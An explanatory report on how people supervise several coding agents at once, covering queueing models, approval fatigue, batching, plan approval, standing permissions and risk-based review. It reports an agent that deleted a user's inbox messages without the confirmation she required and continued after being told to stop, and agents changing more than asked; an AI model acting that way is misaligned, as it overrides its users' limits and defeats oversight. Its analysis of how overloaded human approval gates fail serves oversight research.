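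### An experiment with a better dashboard

Long and colleagues also tested whether software could help developers manage more agents. Their tool, ParallelPilot, identifies which jobs depend on each other or would change the same file, and proposes how to divide them among agents. It keeps a summary of each session, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

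Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without, in varied order. Each project had six tickets, or requested changes. Two tickets required edits to the same file, two had to be done in sequence, and two were independent. Participants had 20 minutes per project. Without ParallelPilot, they could still open several sessions and ask an agent to help them plan.

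The tool raised the average peak number of agents by 41%, from 2.31 to 3.25. Tickets completed per minute rose 63%, from 0.272 to 0.445, and the number of participants who finished all six tickets rose from eight to 14. Because the completion rate rose more than the peak number of agents, additional agents probably don't account for the whole gain. Less waiting and fewer clashes between agents likely contributed, but the experiment tested the tool as a whole and can't separate the effects of its parts.

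The rise in the number of agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because ParallelPilot's default plan uses three, a number Long and colleagues chose after their interviews. Some participants may have just accepted the default, and 15 of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel coding. Participants predicted that they would be comfortable supervising an average of 4.0 agents with the tool and 2.56 without it, but they had used the tool for only 20 minutes.

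Participants also didn't have to review code, handle pull requests or merge the changes. The researchers checked that each ticket reported as finished matched an actual change in the code, which is a much lower standard than a project's maintainer would apply. The 63% gain is therefore in finished tickets, and the gain in accepted work could be smaller. Short sessions also make it easy to remember what each agent is doing. However, the six-ticket limit may have hidden part of the benefit, since most people using the tool ran out of tickets.

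ParallelPilot made it much easier for people to notice when an agent needed their attention, but it helped them much less in responding. On a seven-point scale, participants' ratings of how well they noticed these moments rose from 3.63 to 6.19, and the mental effort of tracking agents fell from 4.63 to 2.75. Ratings for sense of control rose from 3.94 to 4.31 and for success in redirecting an agent from 3.94 to 4.13, but neither change was significant. Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference in how easy it was to verify the output.

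This pattern fits the four parts of interaction time that Olsen and Wood distinguished. A dashboard makes it faster to find the agent that needs help, and a summary makes it faster to recall its situation. Deciding what the agent should do still takes as long as before. Suppose a two-minute interaction consists of one minute of finding and recalling and one minute of judgement. A tool that halves the first minute reduces the interaction to 90 seconds and raises the ceiling from five agents to 6.7. Eliminating that minute would raise the ceiling only to ten.

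The summaries may also make judgement harder. Some participants said that checking each session by hand had helped them remember its details, and that with ParallelPilot they knew less about the code. One became less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. If such a person has to step in later, reading up on the work will take some of the time they saved on tracking.

### How long coding agents run before they stop

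The ratio also depends on how long agents can work without a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, mostly between October 2025 and January 2026. It timed each turn from when the agent started working until the agent finished or asked a question, or the user interrupted it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, far less than the ten-minute run time in the worked example. If a person took 15 seconds to respond to each 45-second turn, she could keep only three agents busy. This comparison is rough because the limit depends on the average run time, which a few long turns can raise well above the median. Also, a turn that ends because the agent has finished isn't a gate, although the agent stays idle until somebody gives it another task.

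The longest turns grew quickly. At the start of the period, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By the end, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, though that figure then fell somewhat in late January and February. Nearly every lower percentile stayed about the same. But Anthropic's user base was growing fast, and newcomers give the agent less freedom, so turns could have become longer among experienced users even though the figures for all users held steady.

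By default, Claude Code needs approval for each action, but users can have it approve everything automatically, and experienced users do this more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

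That change lets an agent run longer, but the person still has to watch it, or check on it often enough, to interrupt it at the right moment. Watching takes time even when she never intervenes, and counts of approvals and interruptions don't measure that time.

Removing every permission request would still leave many stops. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to get a password or some other form of access. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

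### Aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation researchers have measured some of the same quantities with more control over the work. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler used recordings from a September 2022 NASA experiment in which 12 licensed pilots each managed either four or 12 simulated air taxis around San Francisco Bay. The aircraft flew fixed routes, and the pilot had to speak to air traffic controllers whenever an aircraft took off, landed, or entered or left controlled airspace.

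The pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale when they handled 12 aircraft. They often made mistakes with both four and 12 aircraft, such as using the wrong call sign or radio frequency. Sending controllers text messages, or using a mix of text and voice, did not significantly reduce the workload compared with voice alone.

Saephan and Sadler timed 1,075 radio exchanges and used the averages in a simulation of fleets from four to 12 aircraft, with 1,000 half-hour runs for each size. They estimated waiting times with a standard queueing formula:

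average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a call and ρ is the pilot's utilisation. As ρ approaches one, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

| Aircraft | Pilot's utilisation | Average wait before a call begins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 5.8 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10.4 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17.5 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 29.5 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56.3 seconds |

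This differs from the machine repair model because an aircraft keeps flying while its call waits and soon needs another, so the queue of calls can grow without limit. In one simulated run with 12 aircraft, the pilot talked for eleven and a half minutes without a break. A stopped coding agent makes no further requests, so the queue of waiting agents can't exceed the number of agents.

Earlier research had found that operators perform worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time or less than 40%. Fleets of six to ten aircraft kept the simulated pilot within that 40–70% band. But the simulation assumes that pilots switch between calls instantly, which Saephan and Sadler call unrealistic. If switching took five seconds per call, ten aircraft would keep the pilot busy 92% of the time, and only fleets of five to seven would fall within the band. The simulation also leaves out all work except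 radio calls. Six to ten is therefore an optimistic estimate for one particular job, and Saephan and Sadler doubt that the band applies equally to every kind of supervision.

For most small drones, US law is stricter than these estimates. Since 2016, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules has limited each pilot to one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Companies can get separate certification for deliveries. According to Saephan and Sadler, five had permission by November 2024 to deliver packages in limited areas with several drones per pilot. Legal limits depend on how much risk a regulator will accept as well as how much a pilot can attend to, so they can change even when pilots and drones stay the same.

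Driverless taxis can reach much higher ratios because the car does all the driving and a remote assistant only answers occasional questions, such as how to get past a blocked lane. An assistant who takes one minute per question and stays busy 70% of the time can answer 42 an hour. If each car needs help once an hour, one assistant can cover 42 cars. If each needs help ten times an hour, the assistant can cover about four. Companies such as Waymo can also let a group of assistants share one queue, which reduces waiting for the same reason that two people do better by sharing ten agents. The number of cars per assistant is therefore a poor measure of human capacity unless one also knows how often the cars need help.

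### Faster people or fewer requests

Pilots shortened their radio calls under pressure, but by far too little to offset the extra demand. When the number of aircraft tripled, the average call fell from 14.6 seconds to 13.6, or by about 7%. In another simulation, where pilots had to keep aircraft clear of other traffic, calls averaged 8.6 seconds with one aircraft and 7.9 with five. These times start when the pilot presses the radio button, so they leave out the time spent finding the right aircraft and recalling where it is, which Olsen and Goodrich expect to grow with the number of aircraft.

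Software can shorten interactions more than pilots did on their own, and ParallelPilot probably did so. But the larger ratios of machines to people depend on machines that rarely need human help. NASA's working group on the subject has suggested that a pilot's workload depends on how many problems need human intervention, regardless of the number of aircraft.

Coding agents came to need human intervention less often. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If agents ran for the same total time per session, the average time an agent ran between interventions became 1.6 times as long. If each intervention also took as long as before, a person who could supervise at most five agents would have been able to supervise eight.

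It is unclear how much of that came from better models. The staff had four more months of practice, and they may have chosen different tasks. Across all users, the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without the jump at each new model that we would expect if capability were the only cause. Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, and concludes that its models could already work more independently than users let them. I think that is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because trust alone wouldn't double the success rate on hard tasks.

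More ambitious tasks partly offset the gain. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In OpenAI data up to the summer of 2026, over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. People who get a more capable agent may give it harder work and end up answering about as many questions as before.

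A person who has to review what her agents produce could supervise only a few of them, even if they rarely needed her to intervene. Suppose an agent works five times as fast as an expert, so it finishes the expert's six-hour task in 72 minutes, and it needs one six-minute intervention. If interventions were the only demand on her time, one person could keep 12 such agents running. If she also spends Osmani's half hour reviewing each result, each agent takes 36 minutes of her time every 72 minutes, so she can run only two. Without any interventions, the limit would still be only 2.4.

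## What happens to approvals when requests multiply

Agents can keep stopping for approval, and people can keep pressing "approve", after the checking has weakened. When requests pile up, a programmer can supervise more agents at once by reading less of each request. She then catches fewer bad actions, and nobody notices the ones she misses until one does visible damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that reviewers may be overloaded long before any particular failure gets past them.

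### What faster approval costs

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the time people spent on requests and the errors they let through. Eighty unpaid volunteers each decided whether to allow 12 actions an agent proposed. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set, and many of these looked harmless. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name is ordinary, so only the earlier step shows that the request is forbidden.

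Each of four groups saw a different approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Median time per decision | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
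| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The groups that took longer caught more forbidden actions, but they also had more information, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra time alone. The last two groups had the same information, and the group with the better arrangement decided faster and approved fewer forbidden actions, although the difference in approvals could be due to chance.

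For a rough model, suppose that the chance of missing a bad action halves with every 20 seconds of reading. If s is the number of seconds spent, then

chance of missing = 2^(−s/20)

For the four times in the table, this gives 57%, 44%, 26% and 32%, fairly close to the actual figures. The model attributes the whole difference to time, so it overstates how much a few more seconds would help when the screen leaves out the relevant facts. It also implies that a patient enough reader would catch everything, which *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives reason to doubt. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

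Consider the programmer whose agents run for ten minutes between requests. For each request, she needs one minute to find the agent and recall its situation, and up to one minute to read and judge the request. Suppose one request in 50 is for a bad action and she spends 40 hours a week only answering requests.

| Reading time per request | Most agents she can keep running | Requests answered in a week | Bad actions approved |
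|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 5 | 1,200 | 3 |
| 40 seconds | 6 | 1,440 | 7 |
| 20 seconds | 7.5 | 1,800 | 18 |
| None | 10 | 2,400 | 48 |

If she cuts her reading time from 60 seconds to 20, her agents do 50% more work and she approves six times as many bad actions. If she stops reading altogether, her agents do twice the original work and she approves 16 times the original number of bad actions. The gate then no longer catches any bad actions, but it still delays each agent by at least a minute and stops all of them when she goes home.

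Whether she should read less depends on how much work it takes to put a bad action right. Cutting her reading to 20 seconds gains 100 agent-hours a week and lets through 15 more bad actions, so it is worthwhile if each one takes less than about 6.7 agent-hours to fix. Fixing the deletion of a temporary file takes far less than that, and of a customer database far more. If every bad action took less than about 3.3 agent-hours to fix, not reading at all would be the best of the four options, and removing the gate would be better still.

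### What developers say they approve

Many developers say they approve agents' requests without reading them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% said they often did. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%). In the same group, 63% required an approval or a warning before risky actions.

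Developers who reviewed their agents' code closely were hardly more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not significant. One likely reason is that code stays on the screen for inspection, whereas a command's effects come after approval and may never show up in the code.

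Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve requests less carefully, so they weren't making up for the extra freedom by checking the remaining requests more closely. Those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were also less careful, with 70% often approving something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

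Although 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say that they sometimes accepted code they didn't fully understand. A survey taken at one time can't show which leads to the other.

These are self-reports from people who chose to take part. Wu and colleagues recruited them through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and most lived in the United States, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The researchers also discarded 251 responses that came in suspiciously fast, and may have removed some honest answers and missed some fraudulent ones. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can also be sensible.

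*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture of habits. Of 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

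But people don't skim all requests equally. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If the requests they skip are harmless, they may lose little safety. They have to judge that from a glance, though, and the auditor's file would look harmless. A short command can hide just as much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

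That work examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Incident reports leave out the sessions in which the same setting did no harm, so they can't show how dangerous the setting is.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission requests, but a careful person would accept just as many if 93% of the requests were fine. Distinguishing careful from careless review requires knowing which requests were bad, or at least how long people spent on them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or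 that don't rise when the agent's work gets more complex.

### Whether attention falls as requests accumulate

People probably read the fiftieth request of a session less closely than the first. Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for later research, but their survey did not test it. Turan (2026) knew of no measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agents' actions, so *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates one. In one version, the reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer had to judge every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. This fell to 42% when software sent only the riskiest-looking 64% of actions to the reviewer and allowed the rest. Because the decline is assumed, the simulation shows what fatigue could do but is not evidence that people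 tire in this way.

The best direct evidence comes from security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 102 students install phone apps from an app store built for the study on 15 weekdays. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. Four permissions, such as deleting the user's photos, were off limits, and students had to pass a quiz on them before they started. At first, the students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

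These students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, about as many as the programmer with five agents answers in ten minutes. Their caution partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to stop the overall decline. Psychologists call this habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps recurring. Some of the decline may instead have come from students learning that ignoring the warnings did no harm, since the apps were safe. People who use agents could become less careful for the same reason, because most of what agents ask to do is harmless.

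In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied how many times people saw the same pop-up message before some of its text changed. According to Vance and colleagues, with more frequent exposure the share of people who noticed the change at once fell to about a third. This finding may depend on what people have at stake. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 study that added a money incentive when replicating research on habituation to warnings, and apparently failed to reproduce the original data.

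Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In three experiments, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) found that people who had grown used to routine notifications also paid less attention to security warnings they had never seen before. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect. If a programmer's agents announce every finished job in the same style of message they use to ask permission to delete files, she may therefore learn to ignore both.

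The closest field evidence on AI agents comes from reviews of finished code rather than approval requests during a run. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents had submitted to projects on GitHub. They approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Average comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

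Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments suggests habituation, but better code would also draw fewer comments, and they did not measure code quality directly. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the date, whereas better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. But experienced reviewers may have approved more because they had learned which jobs suit an agent.

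In one experiment, however, people who faced fewer requests approved a larger share of the excessive ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The group that decided on all 18 spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of the excessive actions that they saw. In a second group, software let eight routine actions through, so people decided on only ten, and they approved 46% of the excessive ones. A third group, which set rules in advance and then faced about 11 requests on average, approved 67%.

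The first group should have done worst if only the number of requests mattered. But the groups also differed in other ways, and 18 requests in under two and a half minutes may be too few to tire anyone. Yan's result is still evidence against assuming that people will use the time saved on some requests to read the others more carefully.

### Watching instead of approving

Skimming requests would matter less if people caught mistakes in another way, and experienced users may be doing so by watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers watched an agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. In Anthropic's usage records, experienced users used automatic approval more often and also interrupted more often, which fits this account. But no one has shown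 that close watching makes up for careless approval. Wu and colleagues also list an untested hypothesis that people who watch and interrupt read requests less closely.

Watching an agent work is a better way to catch some problems than approving its requests. Developers in the survey mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. A request for permission to run tests would reveal few of these problems, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may run the same tests as one that hasn't.

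The programmer can't watch several agents at once. Suppose she looks at five agents in turn, for a minute each. If one makes a mistake at a random moment, she will be looking at it again after an average of 1.6 minutes, so little work is wasted. With 20 agents the average delay is nine minutes, which is often still tolerable. But deleting a database may take only a second. The chance that she is looking at that agent when it happens is one in five with five agents and one in 20 with 20 agents. Even then, she would have to react before the command finished.

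An approval gate makes the agent wait for the person, whereas watching works only if the person is there in time. Watching can therefore replace approval for mistakes that develop slowly or that the person can undo, for instance by restoring an earlier version of the code. The agent also has to stop when told to. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she ordered it to stop. The person also has to be able to see what the agents are doing, which one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said was impossible with subagents.

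People also monitor less well when they have other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected an automated system's failures very efficiently when monitoring it was their only task. The lapses that the researchers called complacency appeared when people had other tasks as well. A programmer with a fleet of agents nearly always has other tasks, because while she checks one agent she has the rest to attend to. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

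More reliable agents may make this worse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a research review that also introduces a scale for measuring the tendency to become complacent, reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. Suppose the agents in the worked example become four times as reliable, so that only one request in 200 is bad, and the programmer stops reading requests in response. She would then approve 12 bad actions a week, compared with three when the agents were less reliable and she read each request for a minute.

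## Approving in batches and approving less often

Approval batching means collecting requests and deciding them together in one sitting. It lets a programmer spend less time on each request without reading less of it. In the worked example, part of the two minutes goes to leaving her own work and finding the agent, and with batching she can do that once for several requests. She can also reduce the number of requests that reach her, for instance by approving a plan at the start or letting a second model answer the routine ones.

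### What a sitting costs

Suppose the two minutes consist of an interruption, the recovery of context and the decision itself. The interruption covers putting down her own work, seeing which agents have stopped and picking her work up again afterwards. It takes 1.0 minute, once per sitting. Recalling what an agent was doing takes 0.7 minutes, once per agent, and deciding takes 0.3 minutes, once per request. A sitting with a agents and d decisions then lasts

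minutes = 1.0 + 0.7a + 0.3d

If each answer lets an agent work for ten minutes, six answers allow 60 minutes of work. The most agents she can keep running is 60 divided by the number of minutes she spends on those six answers.

| How six requests reach her | Her time | Most agents running |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 12 minutes | 5 |
| Together, from six agents | 7 minutes | 8.6 |
| Together, from one agent | 3.5 minutes | 17 |
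| As one decision that covers all six | 2 minutes | 30 |

However large the batch, the ceiling can't pass ten when the requests come from different agents, because each one still takes a full minute to get the context and decide. When each batch comes from a single agent, the ceiling can approach 33. But an agent can't send six requests together if it stops at the first one. It has to gather its questions in advance or keep working while some of them are unanswered.

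Batching also helps less when decisions are slow, because it doesn't shorten them. If a batch causes one interruption of 0.6 minutes, and each request takes 0.4 minutes for context and a full minute to judge, six requests from six agents take nine minutes and the ceiling is only 6.7. Most of the benefit goes to someone who would otherwise return to her own work after every answer, since a person who works straight through a queue is already batching.

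### The price is delay

An agent that runs for ten minutes and then waits for an hourly check-in works one sixth of the time, so thirty such agents do as much work as five that never wait. The programmer can answer their 30 requests in one 31-minute sitting each hour, whereas answering them one at a time would take the whole hour. But a task with 12 successive requests takes 12 hours if every answer has to wait for the next check-in, compared with 2.4 hours if the programmer answers each request at once.

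She could also check in more often with fewer agents. Each row below keeps an average of five running.

| Time between check-ins | Agents open | Her time per hour | Task with 12 successive requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 6 | 35 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 33 minutes | 4 hours |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 32 minutes | 6 hours |
| 60 minutes | 30 | 31 minutes | 12 hours |

Five running agents produce 30 requests an hour whatever the interval, and handling those takes 30 minutes. Each sitting adds only one more minute. Moving from a 12-minute interval to an hourly one therefore saves her four minutes an hour but makes every task take five times as long. She also gets 29 unbroken minutes instead of five, which may matter more to her than the four minutes saved. The table assumes that every run lasts exactly ten minutes. With irregular runs she would need a few more agents,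 about 12 instead of ten for the 20-minute interval.

Throughput is the same in every row. Six agents that take 2.4 hours per task finish 2.5 tasks an hour, and so do 30 agents that take 12 hours each. Batching therefore suits someone with a long list of independent tasks, if she can find 30 that don't interfere with one another. It hurts when one long chain of steps has to be finished soon, because extra agents can't shorten the chain.

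Long gaps may also make each answer take longer. *The Orchestration Tax is You* (Osmani, 2026) recommends reviewing four agents in one sitting because returning to each one cold takes more effort. But a reviewer also returns cold to an agent that has waited nearly an hour. If the wait adds one minute per agent to the time needed to recover context, the hourly sitting for 30 agents grows from 31 minutes to 61, which wipes out the time saved.

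Thirty decisions in a row could also dull her attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own files may do better. The decline is still a reason to keep sittings short.

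No published experiment seems to have compared batched approvals with single ones. The three components of interaction time are invented for illustration, so the true saving could be larger or smaller.

### Working while an answer is pending

Delay matters much less if the agent can do other work while it waits, as in the sales-report example. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a system whose runs can end with a list of open questions. The person answers them all at once, and the next run continues from the work already done. One run had reported its status as blocked, with six requests and waivers open, when it was only waiting for a person.

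An agent can also assume that the answer will be yes and carry on provisionally. Suppose it reaches a request every ten minutes, the programmer looks in once an hour, and a refusal wipes out everything the agent did after that request. If q is the chance that she refuses any one request, the work that survives from each hour is on average

10 × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)⁵] minutes

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests. At that rate, about 56 of the agent's 60 minutes of work would be kept, compared with ten if it had waited. Users reject 39% of plans, and at that rate 24 minutes would be kept, which is still more than ten. Five agents working this way would need 13.5 minutes of her time per hour. The task with 12 successive requests would take a little over two hours if she refused none of them.

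In this arrangement, the agent needs approval only before its provisional work becomes permanent, rather than before each action. That requires a way to undo the work. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes a system that runs safe tool calls in advance and holds unsafe ones until it receives a final signal to commit. YoloFS lets an agent change files in a staging area, and a person reviews the accumulated changes before they take effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares YoloFS with its own system. Staging areas and snapshots cannot undo some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger.

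Provisional work also carries the risk, which the formula leaves out, that the programmer approves something wrong and the agent builds on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 successive requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous ones. Nobody told the agents when they had made a mistake. On average they completed 51% of the chains. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code, and agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of test failures.

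In that experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed and allowed one attempt at repair, which raised completion to 59%. A correction helps later requests most if it comes before they start, so frequent check-ins do more than keep agents busy. However, the failure messages came from hidden tests that checked against the right answer, and a programmer skimming 30 requests might not notice an error.

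### Approving a plan at the start

A programmer can avoid some approval requests by settling the direction of the task beforehand. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent normally reads files and explores but doesn't edit the source code until she approves a written plan. Once the agent has written one, she can tell it to keep planning, or approve the plan and either review each edit herself or let an automated check replace most requests.

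If a plan takes six minutes to read and removes nine of a task's 12 requests, the task takes 12 minutes of her time instead of 24, and she can supervise up to ten agents instead of five. She still decides the agent's goal and general approach, but she gives up a say in most of the individual steps, including those the agent adds after discovering something the plan didn't cover.

Reviewing plans is a good way to catch the mistakes that developers most often try to correct. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and a plan exposes the ambiguity before any work depends on it. Among developers who stepped in because agents had changed more than requested, 59% wanted a check-in whenever an agent departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the others.

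Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission requests. The difference in care may be smaller than that rate implies, because plans may be wrong more often and rejecting a plan is also how a user asks for a small change.

An error in a plan affects every step that follows. Suppose the programmer approves a plan that stores the shop's invoice dates in the wrong time zone, and ten agents each carry out a part of it. All ten build on the error, and their tests may pass because the tests make the same assumption. She needs some way to intervene later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen at the start doesn't satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk systems and interrupt them. That takes permissions that someone can revoke partway through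 and a control that can stop an action.

### Standing permissions

A standing permission approves a class of requests in advance. The programmer might let her agents run the shop's tests without asking. If half of her 1,200 weekly requests are to run tests, the rule saves her 20 hours a week and doubles the average run time to 20 minutes.

The number of bad requests that get through depends on how risky the class is. At the earlier rate of one bad request in 50, the 600 requests would include 12 bad ones, and all 12 would go ahead. If she had read each request for a minute, she would have let one or two through. A rule that covers only the shop's test command probably carries far less risk than that, while one that covers every Python program probably carries more, because a Python program can do almost anything.

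Many developers write broad permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and that most of these rules allowed any command or any program in a language such as Python. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similar rules at OpenAI, including one that always allowed the agent to start another agent with no restrictions. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls this permission laundering because people tired of approving requests grant far more access than the work needs.

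People outside the software industry may have the opposite problem. Before the simulated day began, one group in Yan's experiment set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They could allow each kind, forbid it or ask to decide each time. They chose to decide each time in 114 of 140 rules. They spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the time spent setting the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved every action individually. The difference could be due to chance. A longer day would have spread the time spent setting the rules over more actions.

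Of the excessive actions that went ahead in that group, people approved 133 on the spot, and their rules let through only 15. So the weak protection in this experiment came mainly from on-the-spot approvals. A rule that allows every Python program could let through a much larger share.

A mistaken rule can do more damage than mistakenly approving one action, because it allows every action of its kind, by every agent that shares the settings, until somebody notices. Making permissions expire when the task ends can limit the damage. Software can choose the permissions for each task, but *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found that a language model withheld at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks, and a smaller classifier did so in 21%. At those rates, about three to six of 30 agents would lack a permission they needed.

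### Gates only on risky actions

A programmer may prefer to let most actions through and review only those that could do lasting harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing the level of human approval on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers similarly wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

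Suppose software sends the programmer only the riskiest tenth of her 1,200 weekly requests. At four minutes each, the 120 requests take eight hours instead of 40, and the ceiling rises to 25 agents. If this tenth contains 90% of the week's 24 bad actions, two or three go ahead unreviewed. Provided she catches every bad action among the 120, that is about as many as she would have missed by spending a minute on each of the 1,200. If the tenth contains only half of the bad actions, 12 go ahead unreviewed.

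Almost everything therefore depends on the ranking, and requests are hard to rank from their text alone. Wu, Chen and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes old build files and recompiles a project. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, with a different build script, it deletes the source code and its history. Software that reads only the command would give it the same score in both projects.

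Risk also depends on the safeguards around an action. Osmani suggests asking how soon people would notice a mistake, how cleanly they could undo it, and what would prove the work right. By those criteria, changes to a payment system with strong tests and a reliable way to roll back could need less supervision than automated documentation that nobody can check against an authoritative source.

Here the programmer still decides the serious cases, and she or somebody else decides what counts as serious. Setting that threshold wrongly works like a mistaken standing permission, whereas a wrong decision about a single case affects only one action. The wrong threshold is also harder to notice, because nobody sees the requests that fall below it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the right number of requests as an unsolved problem, since too many lead people to approve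 mechanically, and too few may mean that a request comes only after an irreversible step.

### Inspecting a sample

Factories that can't test every item inspect a sample and accept or reject the whole batch, a method called acceptance sampling. A programmer could do the same with her agents' actions. If a share p of the actions is bad and she inspects n of them at random, the chance that she finds nothing wrong is

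(1 − p)ⁿ

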